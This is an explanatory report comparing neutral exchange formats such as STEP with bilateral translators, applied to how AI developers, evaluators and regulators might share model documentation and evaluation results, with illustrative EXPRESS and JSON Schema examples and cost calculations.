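# Neutral Exchange Formats and Bilateral Translators for AI Model Documentation and Safety Evidence

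## What is exchanged, between whom, and in which three ways

A neutral exchange format is a shared form for data that no single party owns. Organisations with different software exchange records by translating them into the shared form before sending them and into their own form on receipt. The main alternative is the bilateral translator, a program or procedure that converts one organisation's records directly into another's. Car and aircraft makers have had to choose between the two since about 1980, because their computer-aided design systems could not read one another's files. The best-known neutral format developed to solve this problem is STEP, the Standard for the Exchange of Product model data, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes as ISO 10303.

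The organisations that build, test and oversee AI systems now have a similar difficulty. A developer describes a model in one form, an outside tester keeps its results in another, and a regulator wants a report in a third. Even public test scores vary in format. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) gathered results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, or standard tests, and counted 31 reporting formats among them.

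### Who passes what to whom

Developers train the models and hold most of the information about them. Outside evaluators test those models. Auditors check whether a developer's procedures and claims meet a stated standard, and may do so without running the model. Regulators collect some of this information by law. Downstream companies, which build products on models they did not train, need enough of it to use the models sensibly.

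European Union rules cover much of this exchange. The AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission presents a Code of Practice as a way for them to show that they comply. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk (the large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause), according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). They are exempt if they can show that the model is comparably safe already, or if a reasonable search finds no evaluator. The Commission's *Model Documentation Form* is for describing the model itself, and has a column for each of three readers: the AI Office (the Commission's supervisor for these models), national authorities and downstream companies. Providers should give downstream companies their part without being asked,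 but the authorities get theirs only when the AI Office requests it.

Four kinds of record pass between these parties.

- Model documentation is a structured description of an AI model. In the Commission's form, for example, a developer states the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to two significant figures for the AI Office, and only as a range, such as 50 to 100 billion, for downstream companies.
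- An evaluation record is a test result together with the settings needed to interpret it, such as a score of 30% on a set of hacking exercises along with the model version, the tools the model had and the number of attempts it could make.
- An incident report is an account of harm or near-harm involving an AI system, which someone sends to an authority or a database. A developer's notice that an AI agent had deleted patient records at a hospital would be one.
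- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use: for instance, that a chatbot cannot give a novice useful help with a dangerous pathogen, because it failed the relevant tests and filters block the remaining routes.

In practice the four overlap. Under the Code, a developer must submit a Safety and Security Model Report before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists the report's contents as risk identification and analysis, mitigations, model behaviour and external evaluations, which makes it close to a safety case with evaluation records inside it. Incident reporting is a separate duty, which CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, includes among the obligations on providers of the most advanced models. More than one body may also design a form for the same kind of record.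 In July 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, released its own draft templates for public AI documentation, so a developer that works in both the US and the EU may end up describing the same model twice.

### Native formats and schemas

Each party keeps its records in a native format, the form that its own software and staff work with. One example is the log files of Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source program for testing language models. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, a log stores the task, model and creation time under `eval`, the test steps and generation settings under `plan`, the overall scores under `results`, and the token counts (how much text went in and out) under `stats`. It stores each exercise under `samples`, with its input, output, target and score. Logs come in two file types, one compact and one plain text, and the institute urges users to read both through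 its own software functions rather than open the text directly. A native format can therefore be public and well documented but still work best with the tool that made it.

A schema is a machine-readable definition of which fields a record has, what values they may take and how they relate. With a schema, a program can reject a log whose `status` is not "started", "success" or "error". The Commission's form, by contrast, is a Word document with fields and advice on length (20 words for the model's architecture), but a person has to read each box and decide what belongs in it.

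### One result by three routes

Suppose a developer has used Inspect to test whether a new model can break into computer networks. The model succeeded in 12 of 40 exercises, and this result has to reach a regulator's file before release. In *Economic Impact Assessment of the International Standard for the Exchange of Product Model Data*, Gallaher, O'Connor and Phelps (2002) set out three ways manufacturers could move a design from one company to another, and the developer and regulator can use the same three to exchange the test result.

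In the simplest arrangement, everyone uses one system. The regulator installs Inspect, opens the developer's log without converting it, and can look at all 40 exercises as well as the headline 30%. But every developer and evaluator has to run every test in Inspect, even if it doesn't suit the test. Gallaher and colleagues report that manufacturers found a single system hard to enforce even inside one company, because departments had different needs. Large customers imposed their systems on suppliers anyway. Ford, General Motors and DaimlerChrysler each demanded a different design system, so a supplier to all three had to buy and maintain all three. An evaluator with several large clients could also end up having to maintain a different system for each.

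A single system can also use more than one format. Version 0.3.206 of Inspect introduced a condensed log format, and UK AISI warns that users of Inspect Scout, a companion tool for analysing transcripts, need version 0.4.22 or later to read it.

The second arrangement is a bilateral translator. The regulator keeps its own database, and someone writes a program that converts Inspect logs into entries in it. Similar programs exist for other pairs of formats. Transluce's *Inspect* page documents helper functions that convert Inspect logs into the format of Docent, Transluce's tool for studying the behaviour of AI agents. The translator can also be a person, such as a developer's employee who reads "12 of 40" off a screen and types "30%" into a box. That works, but the entry leaves out the 40 individual exercises, and also the settings unless the box has room for them.

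A second developer with different testing software needs a second translator. Sending structured results back from the regulator requires another translator in the opposite direction. Someone has to revise each translator whenever the software at either end changes. A direct translator also requires vendors to disclose how their products store data, which they are reluctant to tell competitors. Gallaher and colleagues take this last point from earlier work on design software.

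The third arrangement splits the translation in two, with a neutral format in the middle. A pre-processor converts the sender's native format into the neutral file, and a post-processor converts that file into the receiver's native format. Neither half requires knowledge of the other party's software. For the hacking test, the pre-processor already exists. Batzner and colleagues wrote a converter from Inspect logs into a shared schema for evaluation results. It takes the scores from `results`, the starting time from `stats` and the model's name from `eval`. It can also replace a name such as "openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini", which partly describes how the tester reached the model, with "openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18", which identifies a particular version. If the location of the test data does not match the pattern that the converter looks for, the converter puts the original details in an extension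 field, a place in a schema for information that the standard does not define.

At the regulator's end, a post-processor (hypothetical in this example) would load the neutral file into the regulator's database. The next developer to use different software would supply its own pre-processor, and the regulator would change nothing. However, information arrives in usable form only if the schema has a field for it. An extension field will carry the rest, but the receiver may not know what to do with it.

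Gallaher and colleagues rated the three arrangements like this:

| Arrangement | Interoperability | Financial outlay | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single system | High | Low | Low |
| Custom translators | High | High | Low |
| Neutral format | Medium | Low | High |

The "medium" is a little odd, because their prose suggests the opposite. It says that the neutral format "maximizes interoperability", which is "significantly lacking" under custom translators. Both judgements are probably right, but about different things. A translator built for two particular systems can lose less information than converting through a third format, but most pairs of systems across an industry will never get one.

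### Syntax, field names and meaning

Two parties can agree on how to write a record at three levels: syntax, field names and meaning. If they agree on syntax, the receiver's program can parse the file. If they agree on field names, both put the score under `score` and the model under `model`. If they agree on meaning, the same entry in the same field stands for the same thing to both. It is easy to mistake agreement on the first two levels for full agreement.

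For example, two testers might each record a result in JSON, a common text format for structured data, using the fields `model`, `dataset`, `metric` and `score`. In both files, the model is Llama-2-7B, the dataset is WikiText and the metric is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. One score is 5.47 and the other is 8.79. Any program can read both files and match their fields. A regulator who compared the scores this way might conclude that one tester had made a mistake, or that the model had improved a great deal between the tests.

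Both conclusions would be wrong. The scores come from a comparison by Batzner and colleagues of two pieces of testing software. Each computes

perplexity = exp(*L* / *N*)

where *L* is the model's total prediction error over the text (its summed cross-entropy loss). *L* is identical in the two cases. The first program sets *N* to the number of tokens, the word fragments that a language model works with, and the second sets it to the number of words. A text has fewer words than tokens, so the second program divides by a smaller number and gets a higher score. A regulator could not repair this with a standard correction either, since the gap varies by model. For another model, OPT-6.7B, the two scores are 10.86 and 12.29.

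One remedy is to add a field for the denominator, so that a program can check it. But this helps only with differences that somebody has anticipated, and people discover many of them later. For example, testers reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B, on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. Batzner and colleagues recount that the 15-point gap came from different testing software, which a `benchmark` field would not have revealed because it would have contained "MMLU" in both records.

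The three arrangements differ in how hard it is to ensure that a score means the same thing to sender and receiver. People who share one system already agree on most of the meaning, since the same code produced all the scores, although they can still choose different settings. Someone writing a bilateral translator can examine both programs, notice that one counts tokens and the other words, and convert the scores or refuse to. The designers of a neutral format have the hardest task, because they must define "perplexity" once, precisely enough that senders and receivers they have never met will implement it the same way.

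### The question, and why STEP is the usual model

Developers, evaluators, auditors, regulators and downstream companies could exchange records through a common schema or through a separate translation for each pair that needs one. The better choice may differ among the four kinds of record, because a parameter count fits in a schema field much more easily than an argument about pathogens does.

STEP is the natural precedent because its designers faced the same problem. *STEP The Grand Experience* (Kemmerer, 1999) reports that most companies find it difficult to enforce a common set of design tools within their own organisation, "much less across (multiple) supply chains". STEP's designers used a neutral file to avoid the need for common tools. AI developers, government institutes and regulators in different countries have, if anything, less power to impose software on one another than a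 car maker has over its suppliers.

STEP's designers had also seen ambiguous definitions cause trouble in the dominant neutral format before it, the Initial Graphics Exchange Specification (IGES). According to Gallaher and colleagues, the ambiguity led software vendors to build differing versions of IGES, and users again had files that did not transfer properly. STEP's designers responded by defining the content of a record far more formally and planning for testing from the outset. According to Kemmerer, STEP was the first ISO standard whose developers used formal information modelling, and the first to include a specification for conformance testing, which checks whether a file or a translator obeys the standard.

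## How STEP describes and transfers a product design

### From IGES to STEP

IGES began at a US Air Force meeting in September 1979. According to Kemmerer, a General Electric representative challenged a panel of design-software vendors to stop blocking data exchange. One vendor replied that the vendors would disclose the structure of their databases if Boeing and General Electric handed over the translators they had already written. Both sides kept the deal, and a small team from the two manufacturers and the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, finished a first draft in 1980. It became an American national standard in 1981.

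The IGES team's contract gave it three months to publish a draft, which covered only geometry, graphics and annotations, roughly what a paper drawing shows. When McDonnell Aircraft later reviewed IGES for the Air Force, it found that the format offered several ways to record the same information, so a receiver had to know which "flavor" the sender's translator had written to interpret a file properly. Vendors also implemented different portions of IGES, so two companies had to agree beforehand on what they would exchange.

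The hardest fault to fix was that an IGES file held the lines and symbols of a drawing without their meaning. A circle on a part could be a hole or a mark on the surface. A machinist might use the rest of the drawing to work out which it was, but a program that plans the drilling could not.

Some of the failures came from unfinished software. The French aircraft maker Aerospatiale tested IGES, concluded that the specification did not work and started a French format instead. But it had tested trial versions of translators from two vendors, which, according to their documentation, handled only points, lines, arcs and text notes, so the test could not show whether the format or the translators were at fault. German car makers wrote another format for curved surfaces. By the mid-1980s, three countries each had their own neutral format, which undermined the purpose of having one.

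The ISO committee responsible for STEP first met in 1984. Its members at first wanted one model to cover all product data, but a 1988 draft of that model won little support when ISO members voted on it. The committee then divided the standard into separate parts, fixed the contents of the first release in June 1990 and sent it out for a vote early in 1993. The release became an international standard in December 1994, according to Kemmerer, and the cover of Part 21, which defines the file format, is dated 15 December 1994 (ISO, *Industrial automation systems and integration*, 1994).

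### Entities and rules in EXPRESS

Part 11 of STEP defines EXPRESS, the language for writing STEP's schemas. Part 21 defines a text file format for data that follow such a schema. The STEP committee separated the schema language from the file format so that it could extend a schema without changing the format, and so that programmers could use the same schema with a database instead of a file.

An EXPRESS schema consists mainly of entities. An entity is a kind of thing, such as a car, and its attributes are the facts to record about it, such as its manufacturer and serial number. Each attribute has a type, which may be text, a number or another entity. An entity can also be a subtype of another, inheriting its attributes and rules.

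A schema checks data mainly through two kinds of rule. A `UNIQUE` rule stops two instances from having the same value. In Kemmerer's example of a car register, serial numbers may repeat between manufacturers but not within one, so the rule would apply to manufacturer and serial number together. A `WHERE` rule is a condition that every instance must meet. Without one, even a formal schema can be too loose. One of Kemmerer's examples defines a person's age simply as an integer, which permits an age of −5 or 4,000 and leaves out the unit.

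Here is an EXPRESS schema for the hacking test described earlier, in which a model solved 12 of 40 exercises. It is an illustration and is not part of any standard.

```
SCHEMA evaluation_exchange;

TYPE positive_count = INTEGER;
WHERE
  above_zero : SELF > 0;
END_TYPE;

ENTITY metric;
  name    : STRING;
  lowest  : REAL;
  highest : REAL;
UNIQUE
  one_entry : name;
WHERE
  in_order : lowest < highest;
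END_ENTITY;

ENTITY evaluation_result;
  model     : STRING;
  benchmark : STRING;
  measure   : metric;
  score     : REAL;
WHERE
  in_range : (measure.lowest <= score) AND (score <= measure.highest);
END_ENTITY;

ENTITY counted_result
  SUBTYPE OF (evaluation_result);
  solved    : INTEGER;
  exercises : positive_count;
WHERE
  possible : (0 <= solved) AND (solved <= exercises);
  agrees   : ABS(score - solved / exercises) < 0.001;
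END_ENTITY;

END_SCHEMA;
```

The rule `in_range` requires the score to lie within the range of whichever metric the result refers to, so it works for both a success rate between 0 and 1 and an exam marked out of 100. Perplexity has no upper limit, so `highest` would have to be optional. A `counted_result` has the four attributes of an `evaluation_result` and two of its own. Its rule `agrees` requires the score to equal the proportion of exercises solved, within rounding error.

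### The same result in a Part 21 file

A matching Part 21 file looks like this:

```
ISO-10303-21;
HEADER;
FILE_DESCRIPTION(('One hacking-test result'), '2;1');
FILE_NAME('result.p21', '2026-12-01T10:00:00', ('A. Tester'),
  ('Example Lab'), 'Example converter 1.0', 'Inspect', '');
FILE_SCHEMA(('EVALUATION_EXCHANGE'));
ENDSEC;
DATA;
#1=METRIC('success rate', 0.0, 1.0);
#2=COUNTED_RESULT('example-model-1', 'network intrusion set',
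  #1, 0.3, 12, 40);
ENDSEC;
END-ISO-10303-21;
```

The header records who made the file, when and with what software, and names the schema. Each entry in the data section is one instance. Instance `#2` refers to `#1` for its metric, and these numbers identify instances only within this file. The values follow the order of the attributes in the schema, starting with the inherited ones. The file omits the attribute names, so a reader needs the schema to know that 12 is the number of exercises solved.

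STEP's designers chose a text format partly because of their experience with IGES, whose layout dated from the days of punched cards and was hard to read. Engineers often had to look inside a file to find out why an exchange had failed. Some of the designers preferred a binary format because its files would be smaller, but ordinary compression software later removed most of the difference in size.

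A program can check the file against the schema's rules. If the pre-processor writes the score as 30.0, `in_range` fails because the metric's maximum is 1. If it writes 0.4, the score is in range but `agrees` fails, because 12 divided by 40 is 0.3. But if the pre-processor misreads the log and writes 11 exercises and a score of 0.275, the file passes every check. Kemmerer describes the same limit with a designer who draws a one-centimetre cube and whose software exports a two-centimetre cube, which is also valid.

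The rules are also useful only if somebody runs them. In the late 1990s, companies typically ran them while testing their software rather than each time they exchanged a file.

### The same result in JSON Schema

Designers of a format for AI records would probably start from JSON, which much AI software already writes, and from JSON Schema, the usual language for defining what a JSON record may contain. In JSON the result looks like this:

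```json
{
  "model": "example-model-1",
  "benchmark": "network intrusion set",
  "measure": { "name": "success rate", "lowest": 0, "highest": 1 },
  "score": 0.3,
  "solved": 12,
  "exercises": 40
}
```

And this is a JSON Schema for it:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["model", "benchmark", "measure",
               "score", "solved", "exercises"],
  "properties": {
    "model": { "type": "string" },
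    "benchmark": { "type": "string" },
    "measure": {
      "type": "object",
      "required": ["name", "lowest", "highest"],
      "properties": {
        "name": { "type": "string" },
        "lowest": { "type": "number" },
        "highest": { "type": "number" }
      }
    },
    "score": { "type": "number" },
    "solved": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0 },
    "exercises": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 }
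  },
  "if": {
    "properties": {
      "measure": { "properties": { "name": { "const": "success rate" } } }
    }
  },
  "then": {
    "properties": { "score": { "minimum": 0, "maximum": 1 } }
  }
}
```

The `if` and `then` at the end do part of what `in_range` does by requiring the score to lie between 0 and 1 if the metric is called "success rate". But these limits are constants, because `minimum` and `maximum` in standard JSON Schema accept only fixed numbers. An author cannot write "no higher than the value in `highest`" or "no more than `exercises`". Every new metric needs another `if` and `then`, and therefore a new version of the schema.

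Some validators have an extension that lets a limit refer to another field, but a schema that uses it is no longer standard, and other validators may reject it. JSON Schema's uniqueness check is also weaker because it compares whole list items, so two metrics called "success rate" would pass if their limits differed.

| Check | EXPRESS | Standard JSON Schema |
|---|---|---|
| The score is a number | Yes | Yes |
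| The score is within limits fixed in the schema | Yes | Yes |
| The score is within limits given in the record | Yes | No |
| `solved` is no higher than `exercises` | Yes | No |
| The score equals `solved` divided by `exercises` | Yes | No |
| No two metrics in a file have the same name | Yes | No |
| The test really produced this score | No | No |

EXPRESS is clearly the stronger language, but its advantage is smaller than it looks in the table. The sender supplies the limits that arrive with the record, so `in_range` partly checks the sender's data against the sender's own claims. For well-known metrics, fixed limits in the schema are safer. A programmer can also add the comparisons that JSON Schema lacks in a few lines of code that run after the schema check. The standard then has to include that code, or at least state the rules exactly. Otherwise, each receiver will write slightly different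 rules.

The committee chose EXPRESS without formally comparing the alternatives, and Kemmerer reports that the tools and methods were so hard to master that very few people could do STEP modelling expertly. For AI records, JSON Schema with a short published set of extra checks is probably the better choice.

### Application protocols

Each company needs only part of what STEP can describe. A shipyard needs hull shapes and piping, for example, while a maker of car doors needs sheet metal. STEP therefore has application protocols, which are its version of profiles. Each one selects part of the larger schema and specifies what senders must fill in for one purpose. Engineers usually refer to a protocol by its number, such as AP203 for mechanical designs and their versions.

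The larger schema is a set of shared resources. These are general entities, such as a product, a date or a point in space, that nobody uses directly. To write a protocol, people from an industry map their work and decide which information has to move between its stages. They then define that information in their own vocabulary. STEP specialists find the shared entities that match and narrow them with subtypes and rules. They can restrict an attribute's values, but they can't add, remove or reorder a shared entity's attributes. A mapping table records which shared entity stands for which industry term.

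Kemmerer illustrates this process with a wall in a protocol for buildings. An architect describes the wall by its dimensions and its place in the building. The protocol represents it as a `structure_enclosure_element`, a subtype of the shared entity `product_definition`, and records that it is a wall in the name of a `product_category`. A window in the wall is an `opening`, a kind of `negative_component`, which is itself a kind of `shape_aspect`. An architect would hardly recognise the result, but software written for another industry's protocol can still find the product, its version and its shape because they are stored in the same shared entities.

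This consistency was slow to produce. The committee started 32 protocol projects between 1990 and 1998, and five had become international standards by the time Kemmerer's account appeared in 1999. Fewer than six people in the world could match industry terms to shared entities, so projects had to wait for them. When the committee passed this job to the project teams, it lost its central check that protocols used the shared entities consistently.

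Even with shared resources, protocols could describe the same object very differently. AP203 builds up a shape from faces and edges. AP224, which is for machining, builds it from features such as slots and pockets. To convert an AP203 description to AP224, a program has to work out which faces together form a slot. Developers could also use different terms within one protocol. A draft protocol for machining had an agreed entity for a process but no agreed list of process names, so one developer could write "mill" and another "milling".

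Designers of AI records could borrow STEP's basic arrangement on a much smaller scale. A shared schema would define a model version, a test and a score once, and separate profiles for the European Commission's form and NIST's templates would each select from these definitions. The designers would also need an agreed list of names, which the machining protocol lacked.

### The translators at each end

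Boeing's engine suppliers designed engines in their own software, while Boeing used a system called CATIA, so the models had to be translated. Before STEP, the suppliers sent large models through custom translators and usually had to rework them by hand. In the 1990s Boeing agreed with Pratt & Whitney, Rolls-Royce and General Electric to use STEP for two of its aircraft programmes, so that it could check on screen whether engine and airframe fitted together.

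The supplier's pre-processor wrote the matching entity from the protocol to a Part 21 file for each face, edge and part of the engine. Boeing's post-processor then rebuilt the design from those entities in CATIA's own structures. How well this works depends on the quality of the two programs and on how closely each system's way of describing a shape matches STEP's.

Where the match is poor, the translator has to approximate. Hamilton (2008), in *An INTEROPERABILITY Update*, gives the example of curved surfaces, which different design systems may describe with different kinds of formula. A transferred surface is usually identical or very close to the original if both systems use the same kind, but only a close approximation if they use different kinds, even when it looks the same on screen.

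Software can read an EXPRESS schema and generate code that reads and writes the corresponding files, which saves programmers some of the work. But the generated code uses its own data structures, which differ from those already in the design system. Somebody still has to write the conversion between them, and errors in that conversion can change the meaning of the data. An AI developer who generated code from a shared evaluation schema would face the same problem when connecting it to an internal database.

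The file also records the design only as it was at export. Once Boeing has imported an engine design, it can't tell from its copy whether the supplier has since changed the original. The committee hoped to solve this with shared databases that all parties would work on directly, and it wrote a programming interface to those databases. In 1999, however, companies still used STEP mainly to exchange files.

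In December 1995 McDonnell Douglas used the STEP protocol AP203 to move design data for the C-17, a military transport aircraft, between its sites in Long Beach and St. Louis. The transfer included about 525 drawings and 2,200 parts.

### Mismatched accuracy and lost design history

STEP removed much of the ambiguity of IGES, but two kinds of failure remained common. The first involves geometric accuracy. A solid model must be watertight, which means every face joins its neighbours along shared edges. Computers store positions with small errors, so each design system has a setting for how close two edges must be before it treats them as one. Hamilton found that almost every system had a different default, from 0.01 mm to 0.000001 mm, and that most designers never changed it.

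A system with its accuracy set to 0.01 mm treats two edges 0.005 mm apart as joined, so the model is a solid. In a receiving system set to 0.000001 mm, the same edges have a gap between them and the solid falls apart into loose surfaces, even though the pre-processor wrote the coordinates correctly and the post-processor read them correctly. The sender can raise the accuracy before exporting, but this often fails for complicated features such as rounded edges, and some systems cannot produce geometry that accurate. Kemmerer counts accuracy mismatch among the problems that a standard does not address. Hamilton advises companies that pay for designs to set a minimum accuracy and refuse anything below it.

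The second failure is the loss of design history. In most modern design software, the engineer builds a shape in steps, such as making a sketch, turning it into a solid and cutting holes in it. The engineer also sets rules, for instance that a hole is always half as wide as the plate around it. The software stores these steps and rules and recalculates the shape whenever a number changes. After a transfer through IGES or STEP, the receiver gets a plate 40 mm wide with a 20 mm hole. If the receiver widens the plate to 60 mm, the hole stays at 20 mm, because the rule is gone.

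This loss matters because up to 80% of design tasks, by Kemmerer's figure, adapt an existing design. It occurred partly because software of this kind became common too late for the first release of STEP. A cause that is harder to fix is that each vendor defines features, and the order in which they apply, in its own way, so the receiving system may have no equivalent for a neutral format to map to. STEP later gained a separate part for parameters and constraints, Part 108, but in 2008 Hamilton still wrote that no industry standard covered translating this information between systems.

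According to Hamilton, some companies instead made their partners buy the same software. Others imported only the shape and rebuilt the history by hand, or bought a dedicated translator for the pair of systems involved. Bilateral translators therefore survived alongside the neutral format to transfer the information it could not carry.

### AP242 and how companies use STEP now

In December 2014 ISO merged the main protocols of the aerospace and car industries, AP203 and AP214, into AP242. STEP Tools, a company that makes software for the standard, counts 533 definitions in AP242's first edition that went beyond the older protocols. They describe how mechanisms move, how the parts of an assembly constrain one another, and product manufacturing information, which includes tolerances, the amounts by which a real part may differ from its design.

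Venkiteswaran (2016), in *Interoperability of Geometric Dimension & Tolerance Data between CAD Systems*, explains that most commercial systems attached tolerances to a model only as annotations for people to view. A person could read "± 0.1 mm" next to a hole, but a measuring machine could not determine which surface the text referred to. AP242 can store the tolerance as data linked to that surface.

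Venkiteswaran wrote a translator that gave each surface a permanent identifier and then attached the tolerances to it. The files it produced for three test assemblies conformed fully to the standard. At that time, more than a year after AP242 was published, no commercial design system could read or write it. Similarly, the older neutral formats had failed to transfer tolerances because vendors had not built the translators, although the standards existed.

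Large manufacturers have since adopted AP242. The programme of prostep ivip's *STEP AP242 Day 2025* (2025), an industry meeting in Paris, lists examples of its use from Mercedes-Benz, the aircraft-engine maker Safran, the missile maker MBDA and Japan's car manufacturers' association. The current edition, the fourth, dates from August 2025 (ISO, *Industrial automation systems and integration*, 2025). It covers long-term archiving as well as exchange, which suits products such as aircraft that outlast several generations of software. A fifth edition is in preparation.

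Part 21 has changed more slowly. Its third edition, ISO's *Industrial automation systems and integration* (2016), added digital signatures and references to other files. ISO confirmed it as current in 2022. According to ISO, files that follow the second edition also conform to the third, so companies did not have to convert their archives.

Design history is still the main gap. An unofficial online guide, *AP242 (Managed Model-based 3D Engineering)*, lists the history and parameters specific to each design system among the things AP242 does not guarantee to transfer. A company can now get an accurate shape with machine-readable tolerances through STEP, but if it needs to edit the design as its author did, it will probably still have to use the same software, rebuild the model or buy a direct translator.

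## The cost of pairwise translation and of a common format

### Counting the translators

The usual argument for a neutral format is that it needs fewer translators. Suppose that N systems must all exchange records in both directions. Each system has N − 1 others to send to, and each direction needs its own program, so direct translation takes N(N − 1) programs. With a neutral format, each system needs only a pre-processor and a post-processor, which makes 2N. The neutral format therefore needs fewer programs when

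N(N − 1) > 2N

For N systems, a common format requires fewer programs than direct translation when 2N < N(N − 1), or N > 3. Three systems need six programs either way. Four need 12 direct translators or 8 programs that translate to or from the common format, and ten need 90 or 20. *Interoperability Cost Analysis of the U.S. Automotive Supply Chain* (Brunnermeier and Martin, 1999) reproduces a chart naming 14 design systems used by American car makers and their suppliers. Connecting every pair directly would have taken 182 translators, compared with 28 programs for a common format.

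N is the number of formats, not organisations. Ten laboratories that log their tests in Inspect could share one pre-processor, though some would probably have to adjust it.

Most AI reporting goes one way, from developers to the people who check on them. If D developers each send records to R recipients, direct translation takes D × R programs, while a neutral format takes D + R, with one pre-processor for each developer and one post-processor for each recipient.

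| Developers | Recipients | Direct translators | Neutral halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 16 |

The difference between the two counts, DR − (D + R), equals (D − 1)(R − 1) − 1. The neutral format therefore needs fewer programs only when there are at least two parties on each side and at least three on one of them. With a single recipient, it never needs fewer, because the recipient's own form serves everybody. For example, if the AI Office were the only body that wanted model documentation, its form would be the common format.

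These counts apply only if every developer reports to every recipient. If only E of the possible pairs exchange anything, direct translation takes E translators, and a common format takes fewer only when E is more than D + R. With ten developers and six recipients, more than 16 of the 60 pairs, or about 27%, would have to exchange documents. If each developer reports only to its home regulator, direct translation takes 10 translators and a common format takes 16, so building the common format would be wasted effort. If each reports to two bodies, direct translation takes 20 and the common format still takes 16.

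### Paying for the standard

Somebody also has to write the standard. Let a direct translator cost *c*, half of a neutral exchange cost *h*, and the standard itself cost *S*. The two arrangements cost the same when

*S* = *c* × D × R − *h* × (D + R)

If *c* and *h* are equal, ten developers and six recipients can afford to spend as much on the standard as they would on 44 translators. That is not a lot. At two weeks of a programmer's time per translator, it comes to 88 weeks of work. A committee of ten people who each give one day a week uses up 104 weeks in its first year. With six recipients, a standard that took such a committee one year would pay for itself at 12 developers, and one that took three years would need 33. (Repeated updates raise the cost of both arrangements, and language models that write translators lower it.)

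STEP cost far more than this. Gallaher and colleagues estimate that American organizations spent $198.4 million on it between 1987 and 2001, in 2001 prices, and think this figure is probably too low. Manufacturers paid $81.5 million, public agencies $62.6 million and software vendors $54.3 million. About $33 million went on building STEP into commercial products, which is roughly the cost of the halves. The other $165 million paid for the standard, its testing tools and its trials.

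Whether that was good value compared with direct translators depends heavily on how many pairs of systems needed connecting. At least 51 software packages could handle STEP by the end of 2001, and vendors spent $6.6 million that year on building it in, or about $130,000 a package. Each package needed one translator into STEP and one out of it, so a rough calculation can assume that a one-way direct translator would have cost half as much, or about $65,000. Connecting all 51 packages directly would then have taken 2,550 translators and more than $160 million a year, and STEP would have recovered its $165 million in about a year. If only one pair in ten needed connecting, the saving would fall to about $10 million a year and the recovery would take 17 years, while at one pair in 25 there would be no saving.

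Counting programs leaves out the quality of their output and the sharing of their cost, and both favoured a common format in Boeing's exchange with its engine suppliers. Three suppliers sent designs to one recipient, so they needed only three direct translators, compared with four half-translators for a common format. The companies had direct translators but replaced them with STEP. According to Kemmerer, Boeing then processed its suppliers' designs in 75% less time on the 767 and 777 programmes. No method was published for this figure, so it may overstate the saving. The change still made sense, because the direct translators were unreliable and expensive to maintain, whereas a vendor of a STEP translator could spread its cost over all its customers.

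### Counting the fields that get through

In theory, a direct translator should lose less information than a neutral format. Suppose a developer's evaluation log has 50 fields, a regulator's database has 40, and 30 of these are in both. A direct translator can deliver all 30. The developer's other 20 have no place in the regulator's database under either approach. If the neutral format has a place for only 24 of the 30 shared fields, the regulator loses a fifth of the fields it could have received.

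More generally, let A be the sender's fields, B the receiver's and K those in the standard. A direct translator can carry A ∩ B, the fields that both parties have. A neutral format can carry only A ∩ B ∩ K, which can be as large but never larger. (An extension field may carry the missing six, but not in a form that the regulator's software can use.)

Translating twice also gives two chances to make a mistake. If a program converts each field correctly 95% of the time, a direct translator delivers 28.5 of 30 fields correctly on average. Through the neutral format, each field must be converted correctly twice, which happens about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so about 21.7 of the 24 fields the format carries arrive correctly. To match the direct translator's accuracy on those 24 fields, each conversion would have to be correct about 97.5% of the time.

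Designers of a standard can reduce the loss by adding fields. Brunnermeier and Martin say one advantage of STEP is that it was meant to cover a superset of what existing systems could record, not merely what two systems had in common. But if a schema for evaluation records grows to 200 fields, most of them will be empty in most files, and everyone who writes a pre-processor will have to work through the whole list.

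Which fields go missing also matters. If the six lost fields are folder names, the loss matters little, but if one of them is the number of attempts the model could make, a regulator who receives a score of 30% cannot tell whether the model had one try at each exercise or ten.

The calculation assumes that the direct translator is as well made as the two halves, but evidence from design software suggests that it often wasn't. Brunnermeier and Martin cite a 1997 assessment in which STEP translators averaged over 90% success, better than most direct translation products. STEP performed badly at first, but in AutoSTEP, a trial among American car companies, the share of usable exchanges rose from 35% to 82% in less than two years as vendors fixed the faults the trial exposed. Faults are probably found and fixed more often in a translator with thousands of users than in one written for a single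 pair.

Loss through a neutral format also varied widely between pairs of systems. General Motors sent the same surface models between design systems through STEP and through IGES. From Unigraphics to CATIA, STEP succeeded 99% of the time and IGES 69%. From Unigraphics to Pro/ENGINEER, both succeeded 99% of the time. These tests were small, with 11 exchanges on each route, but a company that Gallaher and colleagues interviewed had noticed similar variation within STEP. For some combinations of systems, 90 to 95% of exchanges were free of problems, while for others a third or even half went wrong. A regulator could therefore learn little about the files one developer sends from an average success rate for an AI evaluation schema.

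### The 1999 estimate: a billion dollars a year

NIST commissioned two studies of what poor data exchange cost American manufacturers. For the first, Brunnermeier and Martin interviewed ten companies in the car industry: two of the three big car makers, five large suppliers and three makers of tooling, the moulds and dies that shape parts. They chose the companies partly because someone was available to answer the questions. They asked each company what it spent on different kinds of problem, then scaled up the answers by each group's share of industry revenue to get a total of $1.05 billion a year.

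Repairing and re-entering faulty data made up 86% of the total cost, or $908 million. Delays to new models accounted for 9%, and measures to prevent problems for only 5%. That 5% includes about $32 million for software that companies kept mainly for exchanging data and about $18 million for translation services. A count of translators measures only costs within this $50 million. Free translators would have saved the industry little if the files still arrived with faulty data.

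The total is uncertain because $456 million, half of the repair cost, is extrapolated from the three tooling firms. Their answers were multiplied by about 50, on the assumption that their combined sales of $79 million were about 2% of the car industry's tooling business. The 2% was a guess, because no published figure gave the size of that business. The tooling firms also had to rework many files for a reason that has little to do with formats. A customer's design describes the finished part, and a toolmaker needs other information to design a mould for it.

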